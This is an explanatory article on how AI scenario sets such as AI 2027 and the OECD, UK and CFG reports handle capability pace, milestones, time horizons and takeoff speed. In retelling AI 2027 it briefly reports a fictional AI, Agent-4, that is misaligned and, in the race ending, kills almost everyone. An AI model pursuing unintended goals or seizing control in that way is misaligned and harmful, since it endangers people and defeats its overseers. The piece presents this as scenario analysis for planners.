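# How AI scenario sets represent the pace of capability progress

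## What scenario sets are and what "pace" means in them

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that an organisation publishes together so that planners can test a plan against each one. Energy companies, climate scientists and defence planners have long used scenario sets, and in the 2020s governments and research groups began to use them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

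Any AI scenario has to assume something about how fast AI improves. This is usually called pace, and it covers four quantities that can vary separately: how capable AI is now, when it reaches some more advanced level, how quickly it improves after that, and how long society takes to put the new capability to use. Two scenarios that differ in only one of these can describe very different decades.

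Five publications from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a story with specific dates about a fictional American company whose AI goes, within 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In the same group's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* explicitly offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

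The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes of future, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI in each class on nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios along three capability trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It also scores each scenario on matters such as security and adoption. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

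The OECD, UK and CFG publications are full scenario sets, which describe alternative courses called branches. The AI Futures Project wrote single long stories, though *AI 2027* divides into two branches.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event and can be scored later, whereas a scenario works out what would follow from assumptions that its author need not think likely. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its work. Hobbs and colleagues also assigned no probabilities, because they could not rule out any of their four classes on the evidence available up to October 2025.

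One argument for leaving probabilities out of scenarios is that AI forecasts have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, cites surveys in which experts' answers shifted with the wording, and a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI narrowly beat chance. An analysis of other questions found more favorable results for the site. But planners still need probabilities. Few plans work in every scenario, so someone has to decide which scenarios to fund preparations for, and Convergence Analysis accepts that this means judging which are more likely.

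*AI 2027* is a scenario, but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of them said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is improbable. Because *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, it is fair to judge it by whether its dates match events. It would be unfair to judge the OECD's stalled branch that way, since its authors never said that progress would stall.

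### How authors build a set

Authors often begin with critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. They give each factor an axis that runs between two plausible extremes for the target year. In its first exercise, in 2023, the UK Government Office for Science settled on five uncertainties with the help of more than 70 experts. Two extremes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

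The 2026 edition has six axes (capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation), each scored from 1 to 5. The team wrote up five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. The ends of each scale are relative, so a 1 for capability still means that AI is substantially better in 2030 than in 2026.

CFG began with 25 candidate factors and kept the nine that seemed most causally independent of one another. It treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest. One of the nine factors is "automated AI R&D", meaning AI agents that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. CFG dropped "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a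 month, because it thought this mattered mostly through the risk of AI with the wrong goals. It also dropped rapid uptake by users, which it saw as a result of other factors. The combinations therefore don't include takeoff speed or adoption speed as separate factors, though the scenario narratives could still cover them. CFG's summary chart has a vertical axis for the speed of progress, but CFG describes the chart's dimensions as not precisely defined and the placement of each scenario as approximate.

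### Milestones and the time horizon

A date in a scenario means little unless the author says which capability AI reaches then. A milestone is a defined capability whose first appearance can serve as a reference point, and its arrival time is the date AI reaches it. *AI 2027* places its events in named months, while other scenarios place them before or after a milestone, regardless of the year AI reaches it.

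The AI Futures Project uses a series of capability milestones. At the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work, and superintelligence (ASI) far outperforms the best humans in nearly all of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, usually meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Two scenarios that both place AGI in 2030 may therefore refer to different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, whereas the expert surveys they discuss use a stricter test in which machines outperform humans at every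 task.

To describe progress between milestones, the OECD and UK scenario sets both draw on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research group METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is shorter.

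The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. The 2025 paper estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster trend from 2024.

A horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and an AI with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100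 times shorter for using a computer by sight. It also reported error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for the newest models.

METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An author who extends the curve to tasks of weeks or months is therefore projecting well past what this collection can check.

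### One curve, four quantities

Imagine a chart with years along the bottom and the 50% time horizon up the side. In January 2027 the curve stands at 16 hours, and it doubles every six months. After *t* months the horizon is

H(*t*) = 16 × 2^(*t*/6) hours.

In January 2030, after 36 months and six doublings, the time horizon reaches 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The scenario's author decides that this is enough for the Automated Coder. The curve then steepens, reaching TED-AI in January 2031 and superintelligence in July 2031. A second line on the chart tracks use. By January 2034, half of all large firms rely on systems at the Automated Coder's level.

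The present level on this chart is 16 hours, and the arrival time of the Automated Coder is January 2030. Takeoff speed is how quickly capabilities rise from one advanced milestone to a later one. Here, the rise from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 18 months. The delay before society uses the capability is four years, shown as the horizontal gap between the first Automated Coder and the day half of large firms depend on one. During those four years, existing AI capabilities spread into products, firms and daily life, a process called diffusion.

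Changing one number at a time shows how each affects the dates. Suppose the starting measurement was double the true level of 8 hours, which METR's error bars allow. The curve then needs one more doubling, so the Automated Coder arrives in July 2030, only six months late. If the doubling time is four months instead of six, it arrives in January 2029, a year early. Neither change has to affect the 18-month takeoff that follows. If the Automated Coder still arrives in January 2030 but the takeoff lasts ten years, superintelligence moves to 2040. This slower takeoff is close to what the AI Futures Project wants governments to bring about. Its co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

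We can use the same chart to check a scenario that gives dates. Relative pace is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. If only four of the six doublings have happened by January 2030, the relative pace is two thirds.

The present level in a scenario set goes out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 but started from a capability profile (a set of separate levels for separate abilities) that describes the AI of late 2024. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science cited METR for a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The upper figure is uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would hardly change that rate. An outdated starting level matters most for a plateau, a branch in which frontier capabilities (those of the most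 advanced systems) stay near their present level, because that level is all the branch describes.

Diffusion can also differ while capability stays the same. Two of the UK scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the lowest capability score, 1. Adoption scores 1 in Slow Burn and about 3 in Open Frontier, where cheap, openly available models spread widely and displace far more workers than in Slow Burn. In the OECD's stalled class, firms keep building applications and spreading existing systems after frontier capability has stopped advancing.

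### Where the distinctions came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff speed its best-known treatment in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises it, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio:

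rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if AI adds its own labour to the research, and slows if each gain takes more effort than the last. Bostrom's three classes were meant to be useful for planning, since a government has options over decades that it would not have over days, but they are coarse for present purposes. *AI 2027* describes a climb within one year and says it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. That whole range falls inside Bostrom's moderate class. The classes also do not specify when the climb begins.

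Research on AI governance provided terms for treating the start and the speed as separate questions. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas uses "strategic parameters" to mean "features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature" of the governance problem, and so determine which responses are suitable or possible. A companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, divides them into technical, deployment and governance parameters. Convergence Analysis adopted the term and defined a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values. It lists the time until transformative AI and the trajectory of takeoff as separate parameters. Many simple sets vary only one of these. For example, the economist Anton Korinek compared scenarios of business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five years. These scenarios vary the arrival time and leave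 takeoff speed and diffusion to the narrative.

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts of technical capability from forecasts of operational deployment and of societal transformation. They also treat takeoff and diffusion as separate sources of expert disagreement. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for plausible, serious futures that have received too little preparation, without waiting for agreement on how likely those futures are.

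In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, it was 2116. Wording accounts for some of this 69-year gap, since the review reports that different phrasings of one question can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's median moved 13 years earlier for the first question and 48 years earlier for the second, so these forecasts, now three years old, are probably out of date.

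## Placing events by calendar date or by capability milestone

After settling how fast AI improves, a scenario author still has to decide when other events happen, such as elections, layoffs, factory building and treaties. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* dates nearly every event, the UK and OECD teams described the single year 2030, and some essayists count from the day a defined capability arrives. The choice affects how long a scenario stays usable and which planners can use it.

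### The month-by-month calendar

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. In late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centres in the world, and by early 2026 its AI has made its research on algorithms 50% faster. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

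Up to this point each chapter covers several months, but from January 2027 each covers one. In January OpenBrain's Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic research, and in February China steals the model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model to the public. The September chapter introduces Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using it.

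The story has two endings from this point. In the race ending, the committee continues development and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. A robot economy grows through 2028 and 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

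To write a chapter for a particular month, the AI Futures Project needed a figure for almost everything in it. For the end of 2026, AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's annual revenue ($35 billion), its computing costs ($40 billion) and the electrical power that AI draws worldwide (38 gigawatts). For February 2027, it gives the share of China's AI computing power inside one protected zone (40%). The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking each time what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

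The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* dates the arrival of a superhuman coder on the assumption that no large catastrophe happens, nobody deliberately slows AI down and supply chains stay largely intact.

In return, calendar dates let the reader see how AI capabilities would affect events that are already scheduled. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Vice President enters the Super Tuesday primaries in March 2028, a month before superintelligence exists. OpenBrain's AI could by then be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the oversight committee has to decide who may consult it, and gives both major parties equal access. An author who didn't use dates could easily miss that problem. The scenario does make a mistake about the election calendar, since the Vice President accepts the nomination at a convention in May, and the parties have for decades held their conventions in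 the summer. Readers can catch this kind of mistake only when a scenario gives dates, and they can check its other dated claims just as directly, such as the prediction that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

Readers can mistake a precise date for a confident one. The AI Futures Project considered its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 AI's effects on AI research start to compound. Yet 2027 is also when the scenario's chapters begin to cover single months, so its most precise dates are among those the group trusted least.

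Calendar dates can also become outdated, and those in *AI 2027* did so before publication. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that during the months of writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In a copy of the early text that a forum user, Manuel, posted online, the authors' medians for the superhuman coder range from 2028 to 2030, and their most likely years from 2027 to 2028.

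The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. In July 2025 it pushed its median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that actual progress has run at about 70–90% of the story's speed. The story was harder to revise than the forecasts because its dates run through every chapter, so in November 2025 the group added a note that it did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

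### The fixed end year

The author of an end-year set describes the world as it stands in one chosen year and can leave out most of the route. Hobbs and colleagues give four possible states of AI in 2030 and describe each partly by the length of job it can handle:

- If progress has stalled, AI quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support.
- If progress has slowed, it does well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days.
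- If progress has continued, it does many professional tasks on a computer that take people about a month.
- If progress has accelerated, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategic goals as circumstances change.

All four descriptions refer to the same year, so a finance ministry can ask what difference AI makes while keeping its other projections for 2030 fixed, such as those for the pension bill or the electricity supply. The Government Office for Science described outcomes in 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people still do better than AI, because a scenario that followed individual AI models would soon be out of date.

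The UK scenarios still describe some of the route to their final level of capability. In both scenarios with slow progress, the slowdown begins after 2028. Chip shortages, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data cause it in Slow Burn, and a geopolitical conflict that disrupts chip supply causes it in Open Frontier. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do, but AI reaches that level "by 2030" in Augmented Growth and "from 2029 onwards" in Transformation Economy. Job losses are far higher in Transformation Economy, where the earlier date gives firms time to replace their staff.

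Take-Off, the fastest UK scenario, also dates its AI "from 2029 onwards". In no more than two years, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, unemployment rises above recession levels, and half of the displaced workers find other work. That might be possible, but anyone writing a month-by-month scenario would have had to check, because they would have had to fit the layoffs, job searches and retraining into the sequence. Someone writing a 2030 snapshot can skip that work, and readers can't easily tell whether anyone did it.

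A snapshot also leaves out what happens after its date, so a world that reaches superintelligence in 2031 and one where progress levels off that year could look much the same in 2030. The Government Office for Science partly addresses this by adding an outlook to 2040 to each scenario. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, the concern is that AI could soon take over AI research completely and bring sudden breakthroughs. For Slow Burn, the concern is instead that a quiet period leaves institutions unprepared for a later jump in capabilities.

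End-year sets go out of date more slowly than calendars, since no single month's events can prove them wrong, but they leave less time to act as the end year approaches. The Government Office for Science's first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, covered developments up to 2030. The team wrote it in 2023, with about seven years to go, and published it in April 2025, with less than five. The 2026 edition has entirely new narratives but keeps the same end year, now three and a half years away, which leaves little time to build a power station or change what schools teach.

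### Counting from a milestone

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counted time from the arrival of "powerful AI" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defined powerful AI as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He expected biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, and called this the "compressed 21st century".

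In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could produce a century of technological change in a decade. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years arriving ten times faster. The roughly six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to about eight months. Legislatures and courts would not speed up to match, so a president's four-year term would contain forty years of technological change.

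An author who dates events from a capability milestone has to define that milestone, say how long each later step takes, and give some reason to think those lengths don't depend on the starting year. Amodei's reason was that experiments and clinical trials take time no matter how clever the researcher is, which would be about as true in 2035 as in 2027.

Placing events by capability milestone keeps a scenario usable if the milestone arrives late. In a statement that the AI Futures Project quotes, Amodei has also said that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. If those dates turn out to be wrong, his argument about the decade that follows still stands. But planners need calendar years for their budgets, and a health department can't work out from "three years after powerful AI" which year's drug bill will change.

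People may also disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder exists inside one company, OpenBrain, in March. The President sees a version in a briefing by May, the public gets a weaker model in July, and most people first hear of the superhuman coder's successor from a newspaper in October. Britain's AI testing institute still doesn't know about the superhuman coder in May, because OpenBrain agreed to share models before deployment and counts only external releases as deployment. A ministry that starts its plan at the public release in July would lose four of the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

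### Rewriting *AI 2027* from its first milestone

The AI Futures Project published a short list of milestones with *AI 2027* that lets readers convert the story between calendar dates and capability milestones. A superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for every cognitive task in AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher, and the last milestone is superintelligence.

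Months in the table are counted from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives. The last column shows what happens if the coder arrives a year later and everything that depends on it is delayed by the same amount.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Original date | Months after superhuman coder | If the coder is a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 0 | March 2028 |
| OpenBrain announces AGI | July 2027 | 4 | July 2028 |
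| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 5 | August 2028 |
| Memo leaks and committee decides | October 2027 | 7 | October 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (race) | November 2027 | 8 | November 2028 |
| Superintelligence (race) | December 2027 | 9 | December 2028 |
| Superintelligence (slowdown) | April 2028 | 13 | April 2029 |
| US–China treaty (slowdown) | July 2028 | 16 | July 2029 |
| Super Tuesday primaries | March 2028 | 12 | March 2028 (month 0) |
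| Presidential election | November 2028 | 20 | November 2028 (month 8) |

The AI milestones can shift to other dates without trouble, and so can the events they cause. For example, the memo can leak only after Agent-4 exists, and the public can buy a cheaper model only after the company has an expensive one.

Delaying the AI milestones by a year doesn't move the elections, so the political half of the slowdown ending no longer works. In the original, the Vice President trails badly in March 2028. The government releases superhuman AI in May and agrees a treaty with China in July, and by September the Vice President leads by five points. With the delay, the treaty comes eight months after the election, too late to help. The memo leaks in October 2028, so the committee makes the most important decision in the story within weeks of a presidential election. In the race ending, superintelligence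 then arrives in December 2028, when the outgoing President has about a month left in office. Changing the chapter dates wouldn't fix this, because the people in charge and their reasons for acting would also be different.

A four-year delay, which is within the three-to-five-year shift in the group's 2025 model, would again put a presidential election at month 20. The candidates and the international situation would be different.

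Chips and buildings are harder to sort. The share of China's AI computing power inside its protected zone rises from zero in December 2025 to 70% in December 2027. In February 2027, when the share is 40%, American cyberattacks on the zone fail to do serious damage. Construction doesn't depend on the superhuman coder, so if the coder came a year late, the zone would be finished first. OpenBrain would probably also own more chips by then and could run more than 200,000 copies of its coder from the first day. Progress in the months after the milestone might therefore be faster than in the original scenario. But a year of disappointing progress could scare off investors and leave the company with fewer chips than it had planned.

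In the AI Futures Project's scenario, factory conversion begins at a capability milestone and then follows its own timetable. Once OpenBrain has an AI better than top experts at nearly everything, in February 2028, it buys and converts car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and the project estimated that converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. Replacing the world's AI chips under the treaty takes several months. These timescales would apply fairly well to a later start, although the project chose them assuming that superintelligent AI directs every factory worker.

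Little in *AI 2027* is strictly tied to the calendar, but the few things that are, chiefly elections and terms of office, determine who makes the decisions. A milestone-indexed version would keep most of the technology, but its author would have to rewrite the political chapters for several possible starting years to avoid losing most of the politics.

### How a definition moves the date

Dating events from a capability milestone works only if people agree on what the milestone is. Two founders of Google DeepMind gave estimates for AGI within weeks of each other in late 2026, but they defined it differently. In October, the Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on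 what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. In November, the news site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg thought "Minimal AGI" more likely than not by the end of 2027. By that he means an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

Almost nobody could pass that test, so Hassabis's definition requires performance close to the best humans have ever achieved. An AI could meet Legg's definition, which requires ordinary human performance, years before it met Hassabis's.

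Suppose a milestone-indexed scenario has mass layoffs beginning two years after AGI. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027 in Legg's sense, the layoffs begin at the end of 2029. On Hassabis's dates, they begin between late 2030 and late 2031, one to two years later, although the scenario is the same. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, since Legg and Hassabis may also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and a 65% chance by some date is a different kind of forecast from an expected range. Still, the two definitions set such different standards that it would be surprising if they gave the same date.

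*AI 2027* also has several possible starting points. A reader could count from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives, from June, when OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei's phrase), or from July, when the company announces AGI. These dates are only four months apart, but superintelligence follows within nine months of the earliest. The AI Futures Project has since changed its first milestone from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, so its older and newer dates don't refer to exactly the same event.

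An author can reduce the problem by choosing a testable milestone and saying who would run the test. Defining month 0 as the month when AI first does a specific task is more useful than defining it as the arrival of AGI, even if it sounds less important.

### The comparison with warming levels

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem, since nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit or exactly what the climate will be like in 2060. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) described many effects by level of warming instead of by date. For each run of a climate model, the IPCC found the 20-year period when average global temperature first reached a given level, such as 2 °C above that of 1850–1900, and recorded the model's results for those years. It then combined the results from runs that reached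 that level at different times. It found, for example, that a hot extreme that used to occur once in ten years would occur about 5.6 times in ten years at 2 °C, regardless of when the world reaches that level.

This works because many effects depend mainly on the temperature and only slightly on how the world reached it. Sea level is one exception. It keeps rising for centuries after temperatures stabilize, so its height at 2 °C depends on how long the world took to warm that much.

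A few effects of AI may depend mainly on the capability level reached, as hot extremes depend on the level of warming. Whether an AI system can find a flaw in a bank's software depends on the system and the software, and hardly at all on the year. Most of the social effects seem to depend on elapsed time too, as sea level does. Job losses depend on how long firms have had the technology, which is why unemployment can be stable in one UK scenario and at recession levels in another with the same capability score.

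The analogy with global warming is weaker in other ways. Warming is a single quantity that scientists measure in agreed units. AI's nearest equivalent is METR's time horizon, which mostly covers software work and becomes unreliable above 16 hours. The world takes roughly two decades to warm by half a degree, which gives farmers and city planners some chance to adjust. *AI 2027* goes from its first milestone to superintelligence in nine months, so society is still far from adjusted to one level when the next arrives. Climate scientists can also test their models against more than a century of measurements, while AI forecasters have no observations of a world with superintelligence to test theirs against.

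It is hard to tell when the world has reached a given warming level or AI capability milestone. Because the IPCC uses a 20-year average temperature, scientists can't fully confirm that warming has passed a level until about ten years afterward. Climate scientists can tolerate that delay, but it would be too long for a government facing the sequence of events in *AI 2027*.

The IPCC's practice of separating effects from dates carries over best to AI scenarios. The IPCC published descriptions of a 2 °C world and separate estimates of when each emissions scenario would cross 2 °C, so scientists can revise the estimates without changing the descriptions. The AI Futures Project now has a model that serves the same purpose as those estimates. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder and superintelligence milestones, and the project updates it as evidence comes in. The project has not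 rewritten *AI 2027* to match, so for now readers who want the story with current dates have to convert the dates themselves.

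## Separating when AI arrives from how fast it then improves

Delaying every AI milestone in *AI 2027* by a year changes the arrival time but leaves the takeoff at nine months. A variant could also keep the superhuman coder in March 2027 and stretch the takeoff to ten years.

People can have a view about takeoff speed without having one about when AI will arrive. Respondents to an expert survey from the early 2010s, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, with no year specified. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30. Across the four groups of respondents, the medians ranged from 5% to 15% for two years and from 50% to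 90% for 30.

The simplest way to separate the two variables is to give each one two values. In this table, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028 or 2038, and superintelligence follows one or ten years later.

| Combination | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | What a government has time to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 2028 | 2029 | Use the laws, staff and emergency powers it already has |
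| Early and slow | 2028 | 2038 | Prepare little beforehand, then write rules and correct them as AI improves |
| Late and fast | 2038 | 2039 | Build institutions for a decade, then rely on them as they stand |
| Late and slow | 2038 | 2048 | Prepare for a decade and adjust for another |

If AI arrives early and improves quickly, there is no time to train a new inspectorate, let alone ratify a treaty, so most of the useful work is deciding in advance who may order a company to stop and what evidence would justify it. If AI arrives late and improves slowly, ordinary policymaking can work, although a government could waste the first decade because nothing seems urgent.

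The other two combinations reach superintelligence within a year of each other, so a forecast of that date alone isn't enough to distinguish them, but they call for very different plans. In the early and slow case, officials can observe an Automated Coder and its successors for the ten years before superintelligence and learn from accidents. In the late and fast case, they have only weaker systems to learn from during those years and must guess which problems the stronger ones will bring. A flexible regulator would probably be a more useful investment in the early and slow case, while the late and fast case favours safeguards that work the first time.

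### How to measure a takeoff

Sarma and colleagues describe a common usage in which a slow takeoff means continuous progress that outsiders can observe, and a fast takeoff means sudden jumps that happen faster than outsiders can observe them. This usage mixes smoothness with speed. A quantity that doubles every month never jumps, but it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Numerical measures avoid the problem by specifying what has to happen and how quickly.

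In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth, quoted by the research group AI Impacts. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than ordinary economic planning assumes.

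This test has the advantage of not requiring agreement on what counts as human-level AI, but it measures capability and use together. If a company reaches superintelligence before its earlier systems have spread through the economy, the four-year doubling may never happen, even if the technology improved gradually. The forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* criticizes using economic output to define either arrival or takeoff.

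Another post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow for years while it is too small to affect the total, then quickly come to dominate it. A commenter on the post worked through an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so this takeoff just qualifies as slow.

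If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was a third of human output. Ignoring ordinary growth, the total would have risen by only about a third in the previous four years. The takeoff would count as fast, even though AI output had grown at a constant rate. Christiano's test therefore depends on how quickly AI output grows, as it should, but it doesn't measure whether progress was smooth.

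Tom Davidson measured capability directly in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the people. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

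Davidson estimated the length of this takeoff from how much more "effective compute" the more capable AI would need for training and how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. Human investment alone would multiply effective compute by about three each year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. When Davidson included AI's own contribution to research and to the economy, the best-guess takeoff fell to about five years. Simulations that varied the assumptions gave a median of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10%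 chance of more than 12.5.

The AI Futures Project starts measuring later, at the Automated Coder milestone, and records the time from there to TED-AI and to superintelligence. In its December 2025 model, the test for each milestone is what the AI could do if it were dropped into the present day. An Automated Coder could replace a leading company's entire coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. TED-AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence could do those jobs too, and its lead over the best human would be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

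These measures cover different stretches of progress. Davidson's stops at roughly human-level AI, where Bostrom's begins, and Davidson expected getting from there to superintelligence to take less than a year. A scenario with a "three-year takeoff" on Davidson's measure could therefore go from human-level AI to superintelligence faster than one with a "two-year takeoff" on Bostrom's. Readers can't make this comparison if an author writes "slow" or "fast" without giving both endpoints.

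### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates the software research of a leading AI company from the present to superintelligence. It uses the same formulas throughout but is described in three stages, because different parts of the work limit progress at different times.

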